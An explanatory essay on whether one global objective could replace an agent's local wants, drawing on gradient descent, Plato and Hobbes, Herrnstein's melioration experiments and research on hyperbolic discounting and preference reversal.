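# Whether one global objective can replace an agent's local wants

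## The question, its terms and the comparison with gradient descent

A man's alarm rings at six. The night before, he decided to get up early and finish some work, and he still thinks the day will go better if he does. But he wants to stay in bed. He can act on that want or on his view of the day as a whole.

The same disagreement arises for any agent, meaning anything that chooses among acts, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. An agent can do what it most wants at each moment, or it can serve one stable aim that ranks whole courses of action. Psychologists, economists, philosophers, biologists and machine learning researchers have all studied versions of this choice. Their common question is whether the stable aim could replace momentary wants altogether, and whether an agent that made the change would stop being short-sighted and stop making mistakes. An agent that feels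 only its momentary wants may also have no way of finding out what the stable aim is.

### Wants, objectives and mistakes

A *local want* is what an agent is drawn to do now, from where it stands, whatever follows later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of wanting in general is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Because the actions depend on belief, a person who is wrong about the facts may act on a desire in ways that don't satisfy it. One desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the agent would act on the first when she thinks she can satisfy either but not both. The weaker desire may persist, as when a man gets up at six but still longs for his bed while he makes breakfast.

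The felt strength of a want varies from moment to moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's readiness to help a child varies with her mood and sleepiness, and is greater when the benefit comes now than when it comes in a month. But it would be odd to conclude that she cares more about the child's welfare after a good night's sleep. So the pull an agent feels at a given moment is only a rough guide to how much the agent wants something, and whether that thing is worth having is a separate question.

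A *global objective* is one fixed standard that ranks all the outcomes, or all the whole courses of action, open to an agent. A resolution to get up early is too narrow to qualify, because it ranks two ways of spending a morning but doesn't help with whether to change jobs. Preferences can also be consistent without being fixed, since a person's preferences might fit together perfectly both today and next year but change in between. Nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that human goals often change and that people often welcome it.

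*Short-sightedness* is giving the later consequences of an act less weight than the agent's own standard gives them. A *mistake* is an act that is worse, by the agent's own standard, than another the agent could have chosen. Both definitions depend on the agent's own standard, so someone whose standard gives next year almost no weight is not short-sighted when he spends his savings in a week. Calling the standard itself short-sighted is a different criticism, which requires an argument that he ought to have another standard. If an agent has no standard beyond the want of the moment, it can only make mistakes about how to get what it wants now.

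### A climber who takes only upward steps

Seven places in a row have heights 1, 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and 5. A climber starts at the left end. She can see only the places next to her, and she moves only if a step takes her up. She steps from 1 to 3 and stops there, because the places on either side, at 1 and 2, are both lower. She never reaches the 7, four places further on, because she would first have to step down to 2 and then to 1.

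The place with height 3 is a *local optimum*, a point that no small step improves on, though a better point may exist further away. Where the climber ends up depends on where she starts. If she always takes the steeper of two upward steps, she reaches 3 from any of the three places on the left and 7 from any of the four on the right.

On smooth ground the same idea needs a little calculus. The *gradient* is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest from a given point, and how steeply it rises. *Gradient descent* consists of repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces the quantity. With a single variable x, a quantity f(x) and a small positive number η that sets the size of the steps, each step replaces x with

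x − η f′(x),

where f′(x) is the slope at x. Changing the minus sign to a plus turns descent into climbing.

*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the curve f(x) = x cos(πx) between −1 and 2, which has a shallow dip near x = −0.3 and a deep one near x = 1.1. The same descent rule can settle in either dip on this curve, depending on where it starts. From x = 0, where the slope is 1, it moves left and settles in the shallow dip, at a value of about −0.18. From x = 0.5, where the slope is about −1.6, it moves right and settles in the deep dip, at about −1.05.

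Engineers train neural networks with a version of this method, on objectives that usually have many local optima. These optima are not always a problem, because random variation in the steps can move the search out of them, and Dive into Deep Learning says that a local optimum is often useful enough anyway.

In the comparison with an agent, a local want is a slope. Its direction is the act that draws the agent, and its steepness is the strength of the pull. An act is a step, and the global objective is the height. What the climber never sees is the map, the full list of seven heights. O'Reilly's *Beyond Gradient Descent* makes the point with the surface of the United States: someone who sees only her immediate surroundings and has walked down into a valley has no idea whether it is the lowest valley in the country. (A record of many slopes can reveal more than one slope does.)

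The climber already has a global objective. Height ranks all seven places, she cares about nothing else, and she never takes a step that lowers it, but she still gets stuck at 3. To "follow a global objective" can mean taking each step that improves matters by its standard, which she does, or choosing the course that ends best by its standard, which she cannot do without the map. Much of the appeal of global objectives comes from imagining that having one also means having the map.

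The comparison is imperfect in at least two ways. First, a hill's slopes come from its heights, so they are always consistent with one another. A person's wants may not all come from a single quantity like height, and if they don't, there is no hill. Second, a climber may care only about where she ends up, but a person has to live through the low ground on the way. Suppose each height measures how well one day goes, and the goal is the highest total. Starting from 3, a person who stays put for four days gets 12, and one who walks gets 2 + 1 + 4 + 7 = 14. Over three days, staying gives 9 and walking gives 7, so stopping at 3 is not a mistake when only three days are left.

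### Four ways to go wrong

Agents go wrong when they plan over too short a horizon, get stuck in a local optimum, hold a false belief about the world, or pursue the wrong objective. By itself, a global objective could in principle fix only the short horizon.

The man in bed has too short a horizon if he agrees that losing the morning will do him more harm than another hour of sleep will do him good, but stays in bed because the harm comes later. A global objective fixes how much later outcomes count, and that weighting is the same at six in the morning as it was the night before. The error would go away if the objective gave the afternoon some weight and he acted on it.

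A local optimum can trap even someone who cares fully about the future. Take a woman who has typed quickly with two fingers for years. Every small change she tries, such as using a third finger for one letter, slows her down. Learning to touch-type would slow her down for some weeks but make her faster for decades. She gives next year its full weight, but she has only compared her method with slight variations of it. Looking further ahead sometimes helps here too. A climber at the 3 in the row of heights who could see two places ahead would see 2 and 1, and stay. One who could see three places ahead would also see the 4, and go. A global objective ranks touch-typing above typing with two fingers, which gives the woman a reason to look beyond small changes. She still has to find the better method by searching or by asking someone who already uses it.

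A ranking of outcomes is even less useful when the agent's beliefs are false, because it contains no information about which act leads to which outcome. Suppose the man gets up at six to catch a train that the railway has cancelled. He weighed the future properly and acted on the right standard, but no train comes. At most, the ranking can give him a reason to check the timetable.

The remaining problem is that the objective itself can be wrong. A pupil who wants to understand chemistry but works for marks becomes good at examinations instead. Machine learning has an exact version of this problem, because engineers care about a network's error on data in general but can measure it only on the data they have. In an illustration from Dive into Deep Learning, the error on the training data is lowest near x = 1.0 and the error on all data is lowest near x = 1.1, so even a flawless search of the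 training curve stops in the wrong place. The gap in that example is small, but nothing in the method keeps it small. A global objective cannot fix this error, because the error is in the objective, and it may well make things worse. A pupil who chases marks all year learns less chemistry than one who chases them only in the week before the examination.

We can call an objective wrong only if we have a further standard to judge it by. The pupil has such a standard, because she wanted to understand chemistry. If an agent has no standard beyond the objective it serves, then by the definition above it is making no mistake, whatever other people think.

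### Plato's measurement and Hobbes's missing summit

People have long hoped that a good enough standard would save them from immediate temptations. In *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato (1924, translated by W. R. M. Lamb) has Socrates discuss people who claim to know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates argues that people call such pleasures of food, drink or sex bad because of the disease and poverty that follow, not because of the enjoyment itself. Similarly, people call military service and cautery good, though both hurt, because of the safety or health that comes later. So people already judge acts by one quantity, pleasure minus pain, added up over time.

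If that is right, someone overcome by pleasure is accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and it is hard to see why he would do so knowingly. Socrates explains this by comparison with sight, where objects look larger when they are near. If our welfare depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, an art of measurement would save us, and what he calls "the power of appearance" would lead us astray. He thinks the same is true of pleasures and pains. Someone practised at weighing them would weigh the near and distant ones together and choose whichever came out ahead.

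Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, which his listeners agree means false opinion about important matters. On this view, too short a horizon is a kind of false belief, and people could correct it by learning to measure pleasures and pains.

However, the argument needs a single quantity to weigh, and the speakers simply agree that it is pleasure. Commentators dispute whose view this is. Wilburn (2016) attributes it to the many and to Protagoras, and thinks Plato meant it to undermine Protagoras. If so, Plato himself may never have accepted this weighing model.

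A correct measurement also has to change what people do. With sight it usually does. A hand held close to the face covers a house, but nobody concludes that the hand is bigger. Whether wants change as easily depends partly on what wanting is. If wanting something is just thinking it good, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively ascribes to Socrates, then correcting the estimate corrects the want. If a want is a disposition to act, the man in bed can get the sum right and still not get up. Socrates postpones the question of what the art of measurement consists in, and in the *Republic* Plato has him admit that the soul only divines what the good is.

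In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denies that there is any *finis ultimus* (utmost aim) or *summum bonum* (greatest good) of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. He describes happiness in this life as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", and says that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped.

A follower of Hobbes can plan ahead and correct false beliefs without having a final end. Hobbes observes that people want to enjoy things more than once, so they try to secure the means to whatever they will want later. He traces the restless pursuit of power to this, since even someone content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping what he has without getting more. He also thinks that people act differently partly because they hold different opinions about what causes what, and that anxiety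 about the future leads them to look into causes.

Hobbes's denial of a final end does not rule out a standard for ranking courses of action, just as the whole numbers have an order but no largest member. He even comes close to supplying such a standard, since he could rank lives by how well they secure the means to satisfy future desires. The standard would be thin, because two people might secure those means equally well and use them for entirely different things. Hobbes offers no ground for preferring either life, whereas Socrates' weigher would compare how much pleasure each contained.

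Neither of them settles whether a global objective can replace local wants, and the answer need not be the same for every agent. For any particular case it turns on four questions:

1. Does a global objective exist for this agent, or do its wants fit no single ranking?
2. Can the agent know the objective *from the inside*, using only what it can feel, remember and infer, without anyone telling it?
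3. Would following the objective help, given the map that the agent actually has?
4. Does something short of a global objective, such as a simple rule or a slightly longer look ahead, do the same work?

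## Choosing the better-paying key and earning less

Someone who presses keys for money knows her global objective, which is to finish with as much money as possible. In 1986 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues reported an experiment in which people had this objective and still earned less than they could have. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues describe the set-up in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993).

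Seventeen volunteers each worked at an apparatus with two keys and a light. When the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents, and then the volunteer had to wait a few seconds for the light to come on again. After 100 practice presses, each volunteer had ten minutes to earn real money. The experimenters advised them to complete as many presses as possible, but did not explain what determined the length of the wait.

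The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2. However, both waits lengthened as a volunteer used key 1 more. Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, plots them against the share of key 1 in the last ten presses, counting the present one. If s is that share, the waits in seconds are

key 1: 2 + 4s

key 2: 4 + 4s.

So key 1 takes between 2 and 6 seconds, and key 2 between 4 and 8. (Because the present press counts, the waits of exactly 2 and 8 seconds never occur.)

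A volunteer who has pressed key 2 ten times in a row is waiting 4 seconds per press. If she now presses key 1 once, she saves 2 seconds, but the press raises s by a tenth, which adds 0.4 seconds to this wait and to each of the next nine. She loses 4 seconds to save 2, so the ten presses take 42 seconds instead of 40. The net loss is the same whatever she pressed before. The best plan is therefore to press key 2 every time, except for the last few presses of the session, when too little time remains for the added waits to outweigh the saving.

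A person who presses only key 2 waits 4 seconds each time, makes about 150 presses in ten minutes and earns $3. A person who presses only key 1 waits 6 seconds each time, makes about 100 presses and earns $2. Someone who always chooses the key with the shorter wait at that moment ends up pressing only key 1, and so earns 67 per cent of the maximum.

None of the 17 volunteers found the best plan. Sixteen pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40 per cent pressed it at least nine times in ten. Some worked through several sessions without any systematic change. Herrnstein, who had tried the task himself, thought a difference of two seconds was hard to ignore. He reports that people sometimes sensed that their choices were affecting the waits but did not know how to interpret this.

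### Melioration and maximization

Herrnstein called this pattern *melioration*, choosing whatever currently pays best per choice and ignoring how the choice changes later pay. *Maximization* is choosing to get the highest total. Both lead to the same choice, such as $10 over $5, when choices don't affect later pay, but they can diverge when choices do. Herrnstein and colleagues call an effect on later pay an *internality* when the person ignores or underweighs it. The word is modelled on the economists' term "externality", a harm or benefit that one person's acts bring to someone else.

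Their example is a person who eats only hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger always tastes the same to him, but caviar tastes less good the more of it he has eaten lately. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it would taste even slightly better than hamburger, so he keeps eating it until it tastes no better. A maximizer often eats hamburger even when caviar would taste better, so that caviar remains a treat.

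Herrnstein and colleagues put both people into one equation. Let C and H be the enjoyment that a little more caviar or a little more hamburger would add today, and let E be the effect of today's extra caviar on enjoyment later, which is negative. When the food costs nothing, a person settles on the mix at which

C + μE = H.

The number μ is the weight the person gives to the later effect. He maximizes if he counts it in full (μ = 1) and meliorates if he ignores it (μ = 0). Between those values, he takes some account of it but not enough.

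The equation does not explain why μ is low. The diner may not know that he will enjoy caviar less if he eats it often, which Herrnstein and colleagues call a cognitive reason. Or he may know this and still find tonight's portion irresistible, which they call a motivational reason. They give the discounting of delayed rewards as the best-studied motivational reason. A global objective could help a diner who is impatient, but not one who doesn't know how his choices affect his later enjoyment.

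Herrnstein also gives a version with numbers, about a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net. She can hit a lob over his head or a passing shot beside him. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time if it completely surprises him and 10 per cent of the time if he fully expects it. For a passing shot, the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. Herrnstein put this to many people, and almost all said they would use whichever shot was working better and switch when the other began to work better.

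That policy settles at two-thirds lobs, where either shot wins about 37 points in 100. But a player who lobs only 39 per cent of the time wins about 44 points in 100 overall. At that mix, a lob wins 59 per cent of the time and a passing shot 34 per cent. So to do best, she has to play the less effective shot more often than the lob. Nobody Herrnstein showed the problem to noticed this unprompted.

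Animals show the same tendency. In one experiment that Herrnstein describes, two pigeons happened to start a new schedule of food rewards with a nearly optimal pattern of pecking. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they drifted towards the alternative that was yielding more at the moment, which reduced their food by more than a third. But Herrnstein and colleagues also cite a study in which pigeons ended up between melioration and maximization.

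### Six versions of a money machine

Herrnstein and colleagues built a computer game to find out when people meliorate. The subject chose between two hoppers, and a coin fell from the chosen one. The subject's recent choices changed the value of the coins in some procedures and how long each coin took to fall in others. Sessions lasted about an hour or less and paid roughly $10. In a typical procedure, a consistent maximizer earned about 50 per cent more than a consistent meliorator.

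Each subject received a score for how close his mix of choices came to the best one:

score = 1 − (distance from the best mix) ÷ (distance between the best mix and the melioration mix).

A perfect maximizer scores 1 and a perfect meliorator scores 0. These are the averages late in the session, after subjects had practised:

| What recent choices changed | Subjects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin value; overusing one hopper lowered the pay of both | 64 | 0.81 when the last 6 choices counted; 0.67 when the last 20 did |
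| Coin value; each hopper paid less the more the subject used it, like caviar | 16 | First session: 0.53 (last 6) and 0.27 (last 20). Second session: 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Waiting time; last 10 choices counted | 24 | 0.22 when the gap between the hoppers was constant; 0.40 when it varied |
| Coin value; last 10 choices counted | 20 | 0.69 when the gap was constant; 0.49 when it varied |
| Waiting time; subjects either gained or lost each coin | 64 | Last 3: 0.54 gaining, 0.61 losing. Last 10: 0.15 gaining, 0.26 losing |
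| Waiting time; subjects received different hints | 36 | 0.14 with no hint; 0.27 with a vague hint; 0.60 with an explicit one |

Someone who chose at random would score near 0.5, so middling scores are not evidence that subjects partly understood the game, and high and low scores are more informative. Subjects generally did worse when the game took more of their past choices into account, because each choice had a smaller effect, spread over a longer stretch. They did much better with coin values than with waiting times, even when the games had the same structure (0.69 against 0.22, with a constant gap). Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that this is because the screen showed coin values as numbers, whereas subjects had to estimate the waits themselves. They add that waiting may also be unpleasant in itself, and that subjects endure it immediately but spend the money later.

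The game with losses was meant to separate impatience from ignorance. Each coin that fell cost the subject a cent, so she wanted as few as possible to fall. The hopper with the shorter wait was now the right choice, because using it slowed both hoppers in the long run. If impatience drew people to the shorter wait, it would help them in this game, and they should have scored higher than when they were gaining coins. They did, but only slightly, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Impatience may have played a part in melioration here, but probably a small one.

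The hints tested the role of ignorance more directly. Three groups of 12 people played the original game, with its constant two-second gap, under different instructions. One group had no hint. Another learned that repeated choices might change the speed of payment, but not in which direction. The last group read an explicit hint, which for half of them began "Choosing the right dispenser repeatedly increases the speed of payoff from both dispensers" and then warned that the left one did the opposite.

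In the final third of the session, the three groups chose the worse dispenser 86, 73 and 40 per cent of the time. At those rates the average wait would be about 5.7, 5.5 and 4.8 seconds, where 4 is the best possible and 6 the worst. So the explicit hint helped a good deal, but only three of the 12 people who read it came close to maximizing, and two others still meliorated. The group with the vague hint got worse with experience, choosing the worse dispenser 58 per cent of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73 per cent in the last third.

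When the experimenters asked people why they had defied the instructions, some had no clear answer. Others said that they hadn't fully believed the hint, or that the waits had led them to doubt it. Their doubt is understandable, since the worse dispenser is faster on every choice and its drawback becomes visible only over a long run of choices. The hint also gave only the direction of the effect, not its size, so a person could believe it fully and still think the two-second advantage worth taking.

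Several people in the two hint groups stated a reasonable rule after the session, although they had picked the wrong dispenser in more than a quarter of their last choices. They may have worked out the rule late, or known it and not followed it. Herrnstein and his co-authors disagreed about which explanation these results favoured.

### Whether melioration is irrational

Later researchers mostly used a version with chancy rewards, which they call the Harvard game. Each press of a key pays a fixed few cents or nothing. Call the keys A and B, and let n be the number of B presses among the last ten. The chance of a reward is

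A: 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10)

B: (2/3)(n/10).

Key A is always more likely to pay on the next press. But someone who presses only A wins a third of the time, and someone who presses only B wins two-thirds of the time.

Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, ran four experiments and found that people maximized when their choices changed the size of the reward but meliorated when their choices changed its probability. Even when the reward was uncertain, people could overcome the tendency to meliorate after a period of practice without reward. The practice may have helped because people who are not yet earning lose nothing by trying the key that seems worse.

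Showing people the long-run totals does not always stop them from meliorating. *Melioration Despite More Information* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2005) reports an experiment in which 22 students made 500 choices for three cents each. After every 10 choices for some students and every 100 for the others, a screen compared what they had just earned with what the best strategy would earn. The students who saw it every 10 choices made $6.77 on average and the others $6.57, when pressing B throughout would have made about $10. Nineteen of the 22 leaned clearly towards melioration.

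The researchers came to think that the short comparisons could mislead, and the game's odds support this. Suppose a student has been pressing only A, which earns about 10 cents per ten presses, and then switches entirely to B. The chance of a reward starts at zero and rises by one-fifteenth with each press, so her next ten presses earn about 9 cents. She has adopted the best strategy but earned less than before, while the screen shows the best strategy earning 20 cents. If she keeps pressing B, the following ten presses earn about 20 cents. Like the climber stuck at height 3, she has to do worse before she can do better, and she gets the feedback when her earnings are lowest.

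The next experiment in *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006) replaced the comparison with a forecast. Every ten choices, one group of students saw what they could expect to win over the next 20 choices if they carried on as they were, and what they could expect from the best strategy, but not what that strategy was. A second group saw the same forecast for the rest of the session, and a third saw none. Students pressed B 37.8 per cent of the time without a forecast, 46.3 per cent with the 20-choice forecast and 55.2 per cent with the full forecast. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 30 students and wide variation among them, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, at least half of every group meliorated overall.

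Neth and colleagues also simulated learners that improved their choices by trial and error. A learner that credited each reward only to the latest press learned to meliorate. To find the better strategy reliably, a learner also had to credit at least the four presses before that. The span has to be this long because pressing A instead of B gains a third of a reward now but loses a fifteenth on each of the next ten presses, so it takes five later presses to cancel the gain. The students' decisions to stay on a key or switch mostly followed the last one or two rewards.

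Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, go further and argue that a perfectly rational player who did not know the rules would meliorate too. They had 12 students make 800 choices each; seven favoured A and three favoured B. They then wrote a program that used Bayes' rule to give more weight to the hypotheses that had best predicted the rewards so far. The program was not told how many past presses mattered, which sequences of presses were equivalent or how often each key paid. Ten presses on two keys can form 1,024 sequences. Only the number of B presses matters, so there are 11 distinct situations, but a new player has no way of knowing that.

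Sims and colleagues fed each student's presses and rewards into the program. After 400 presses, it estimated for about half of the students that pressing B every time would pay the least. When the program selected the keys itself, it also settled on a mix that favoured A. If it pressed the keys at random, it needed more than 20,000 presses to identify B as better, which would take a person close to 24 hours. At an even mix, A pays two times in three and B one time in three, so A looks twice as good. A player who presses B three-quarters of the time is misled even more, because A then pays about five times in six.

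This is good evidence that melioration in the Harvard game need not come from impatience. But the figure of 20,000 depends on how the player explores. When the simulated player repeated its previous press three times out of four, it learned the true pattern in roughly as many presses as the students had. Long runs help because the last ten presses are then often all on the same key, so the player learns what each key pays when used alone. Sims and colleagues are right that nothing in the game suggests using long runs. Still, trying one key for a while and then the other is an ordinary idea, and three students with the full forecast had discovered the better strategy within about 80 presses.

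The figure also applies only to rewards that depend on chance. In the two-key experiment of 1986, the waits followed a fixed formula, so 20 presses of one key and then 20 of the other would have revealed waits of 6 and 4 seconds. The volunteers had 100 practice presses to try this. The case for calling them rational is therefore weaker than for players of the Harvard game, unless we think it reasonable that they never thought of this test.

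*Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, a more recent paper on the game, cites decades of results in which people often chose the key with the higher local rate of reward. Sims and colleagues cite studies in which people recovering from drug addiction, and people rated as more impulsive, meliorated more than others. They reply that impulsive people may simply switch keys more often, which would hide the long-run pattern from them regardless of how much they valued later rewards. They support the cognitive explanation with work showing that people maximize more when the display includes cues to the current state of the game, and less when they have to hold something else in memory. They also concede that their argument doesn't extend to smokers who know what smoking does to them.

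Some of this dispute comes from confusing mistakes with irrationality. A student who presses A throughout is making a mistake, because she could have earned more by pressing B, but she may have chosen sensibly on the evidence she had. Either way, wanting the money more would not have helped her, because she did not know how her presses change later pay.

A player who doesn't understand the game can still benefit from someone else's knowledge of it. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as three meals a day, the nine-to-five working day and the single cocktail before supper exist partly because people left to themselves give too much weight to current returns. They did not test this idea, but a similar rule would have worked in their laboratory, where anyone who followed the rule "always press key 2" would have earned an extra dollar in ten minutes.

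## Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

The volunteers at the two keys lost money because they did not know how their presses changed the waits. But an agent can know every amount and date, make a sensible plan, and still drop it when the time comes.

Suppose a woman can have 50 units of something she enjoys in five days, or 100 units in eight days, but not both. She cares less about a reward the longer she has to wait for it, which economists call *discounting*. If A is the size of a reward and D is the delay in days, suppose its value to her now is

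A ÷ (1 + D).

On Monday the 50 is worth 50 ÷ 6, or about 8.3, and the 100 is worth 100 ÷ 9, or about 11.1, so she plans to wait for the 100. On Saturday she can have the 50 at once, so it is worth the full 50. The 100 is still three days away and is worth 100 ÷ 4, or 25, so she takes the 50. Her preference changed on Thursday, when both rewards were worth about 16.7.

Her preference reverses because of the shape of the curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. She has learned nothing new since Monday and is still using the same formula. A one-day delay takes half the value off a reward she could have had at once, but only an eleventh off a reward already nine days away. Psychologists and economists call a curve of this shape *hyperbolic*.

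So the woman values rewards by a fixed rule, but that rule ranks the 100 above the 50 on Monday and below it on Saturday. A global objective needs a fixed ranking of the outcomes themselves, which her rule doesn't provide.

### Discounting at a constant rate

Now suppose that each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, k, so that A units in D days are worth A × k^D. These are the values of the 50 and the 100 under her original rule and under two constant factors:

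| Rule | Monday | Saturday | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ÷ (1 + D) | 8.3 and 11.1 | 50 and 25 | The 100, then the 50 |
| A × 0.9^D | 29.5 and 43.0 | 50 and 72.9 | The 100 on both days |
| A × 0.7^D | 8.4 and 5.8 | 50 and 34.3 | The 50 on both days |

With a constant discount factor, each day that passes raises the value of both rewards in the same proportion, so the agent's preference between them doesn't change. Such an agent is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that when the time comes it still prefers the plan it preferred earlier, if it has learned nothing new.

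Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when this happens in general. Let λ(D) be the weight that an agent gives to a date D days away. When a day passes, every remaining date is one day nearer, so its weight changes from λ(D) to λ(D − 1). The agent's ranking of plans is sure to stay the same only if all the weights grow in the same proportion, which means that

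λ(D − 1) = c × λ(D)

for some constant c and every D. If a reward available now has a weight of 1, the only curves that satisfy this are λ(D) = k^D, with k = 1/c. Strotz calls this the "harmony case", and he saw no reason why anyone should naturally have it.

His result covers weights that depend on how far away a date is. But a man may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches. Preferences about the calendar can be very odd and still never reverse. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines someone who dislikes pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation on a Tuesday without anaesthetic over the same operation on a Monday with it. He prefers this at every date, so he never goes back on a plan.

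A consistent agent can still be short-sighted. If the woman multiplies a reward's value by 0.7 for each day of delay, she will take 1 unit today over 40,000 units in thirty days. She is following a global objective perfectly, and her choice is right by that objective, which gives rewards a month away almost no weight. Anyone who thinks she is ruining her life has to argue that she should have a different objective.

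### Three ways to meet a reversal

Strotz asked what happens to someone who does not discount the future at a constant rate. If she doesn't foresee that her preferences will reverse, she sincerely intends to wait for the larger reward, but she makes a new plan each time she reconsiders and carries out only the beginning of each. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift, and remarks that people who resolve to save usually plan to start next month.

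If she does foresee it, she can bind herself. Strotz takes his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him up so that he can safely hear the Sirens, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The woman might ask a friend to withdraw the offer of 50. On Monday she would give up almost a quarter of the larger reward to guarantee this, because 75 units in eight days are worth as much to her as 50 in five. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, even though this meant losing interest he could have used.

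Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they knew what they were going to want and what opportunities would arise. Because they don't know this, they will also pay to keep their options open. Binding can also favour the present. A man who borrows to pay for a holiday binds his later self to repay the loan, and Strotz counts this as the same device.

When people cannot bind themselves, Strotz advises them to reject any plan they will not carry out and pick the best of the rest. Suppose someone makes the woman a final offer on Monday of 70 units in six days, in place of both other rewards. The 70 is worth 10 to her that day, while the 100 is worth 11.1. If she overlooks the coming reversal, she refuses the offer, planning to wait for the 100, but later takes the 50 instead. If she foresees the reversal, she knows that she will not wait for the 100, so she accepts the 70.

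This strategy needs no global objective. She has to predict what she will do on Saturday, which she can do by remembering past Saturdays, but she doesn't have to decide whether Monday's preference or Saturday's is right.

### Evidence that preferences reverse

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981), the psychiatrist George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein tested six pigeons for reversals. Pecking a green key gave a bird 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and pecking a white key gave it 4 seconds of access after a delay 4 seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute, so a bird could not get more trials by choosing the quicker reward. During 320 sessions across 11 months, the experimenters varied the shorter delay between almost zero and 12 seconds.

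All six birds at first preferred the smaller reward when it was almost immediate, and all switched to the larger one before the shorter delay reached 8 seconds. With D in seconds, the woman's formula predicts a switch at 3 seconds. When the experimenters made the smaller reward immediate again, four birds went back to it, but the other two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. Those two may have learned something during those months that the formula leaves out.

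These birds made a fresh choice at each delay, so none of them made a plan and then abandoned it. But pigeons will also limit their own later choices. In a similar experiment, they could peck early either for a later choice between the two rewards or for the larger reward alone. They pecked for the larger reward alone when the choice was some way off, but when it was close they kept the choice open and then took the smaller, immediate reward.

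Experimenters can ask people what they plan to choose and then check whether they choose it. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, and half chose a healthy one. When the time came, only about 20 per cent did. Many economists have treated this as a standard case of preference reversal.

However, switching as a reward comes near might not mean that an agent's preferences have changed. Suppose a woman values an apple at 10 on any day. She values chocolate at 11 on days when she is hungry, which is four days in five, and at 1 on the others. A week ahead she doesn't know how hungry she will be, so the chocolate is worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9 to her on average, and she plans to have the apple. On the day, she switches to chocolate four times in five because she learns that she is hungry, but how much she values each food at a given level of hunger hasn't changed.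 We could rule out this explanation only if she switched every time, because chocolate that was better on every possible day would have looked better in advance too. Committing to the apple in advance would also be a mistake, since it would give her 10, whereas choosing on the day gives her 10.8 on average.

Another difficulty is that in many studies, people answer all the questions on one day. They choose between money now and more money in a week, and then between the same two sums with both dates moved later by the same amount. Economists call an agent who answers both questions the same way *stationary*. The woman with the hyperbolic curve is not stationary, and since her curve stays the same from day to day, she is not dynamically consistent either. Other people's curves may change from day to day, so their answers on a single day don't establish whether they are dynamically consistent.

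Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments that could distinguish dynamic consistency from stationarity. Subjects chose, line by line, between $100 now and some other sum in a week (the instructions are in the supplement). At least half of the subjects were dynamically consistent. But a quarter of these were not stationary, so a study done on a single day would have wrongly counted them as people who break their plans. The same study would also have missed about half of the inconsistent subjects, because their choices were stationary. Halevy concludes that a special preference for immediate rewards may not be the main reason people change their choices.

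The reversals Strotz described seem to occur, but they are probably less common than the older studies suggest. Some people who abandon a plan have new information, and others have become more or less patient since they made it.

### Monday's preference or Saturday's

When a preference really reverses, a global objective would have to adopt one preference or the other. Strotz doubted that there was any neutral way to choose. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate for a year, then dies and leaves the next brother in charge. Each brother would divide the income differently, so asking what the family wants doesn't settle how to divide it.

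He made the practical suggestion to trust people's decisions about the future as long as none of the dates is close. On Monday the woman is about as fair a judge between Saturday and the following Tuesday as anyone could be, since neither is today. But she isn't fair in general, because on the same Monday she would take 12 units at once rather than wait for the 100. So her earlier preference has authority over her later one only if none of the options was immediate when she formed it, and that authority cannot come from its being earlier.

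A stronger case for Monday's preference is that Saturday's rests on an error. Socrates held this view in the *Protagoras*, and the economist A. C. Pigou later blamed a defect in our "telescopic faculty". Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees that people often imagine distant pains less vividly, but doubts that this is the whole explanation. He proposes a test in which a volunteer must decide whether some pleasure is worth some pain. The volunteer imagines both as vividly as he can before he learns when they would happen. A pill will make him forget his decision, so he has nothing to look forward to or dread. The experimenters then tell him that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, and he decides against it. When they correct themselves and say that the pleasure would come first, Parfit thinks he might well change his mind. Parfit did not run the test, but if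 he is right about how people would respond, they can prefer what is near even when they imagine both experiences clearly.

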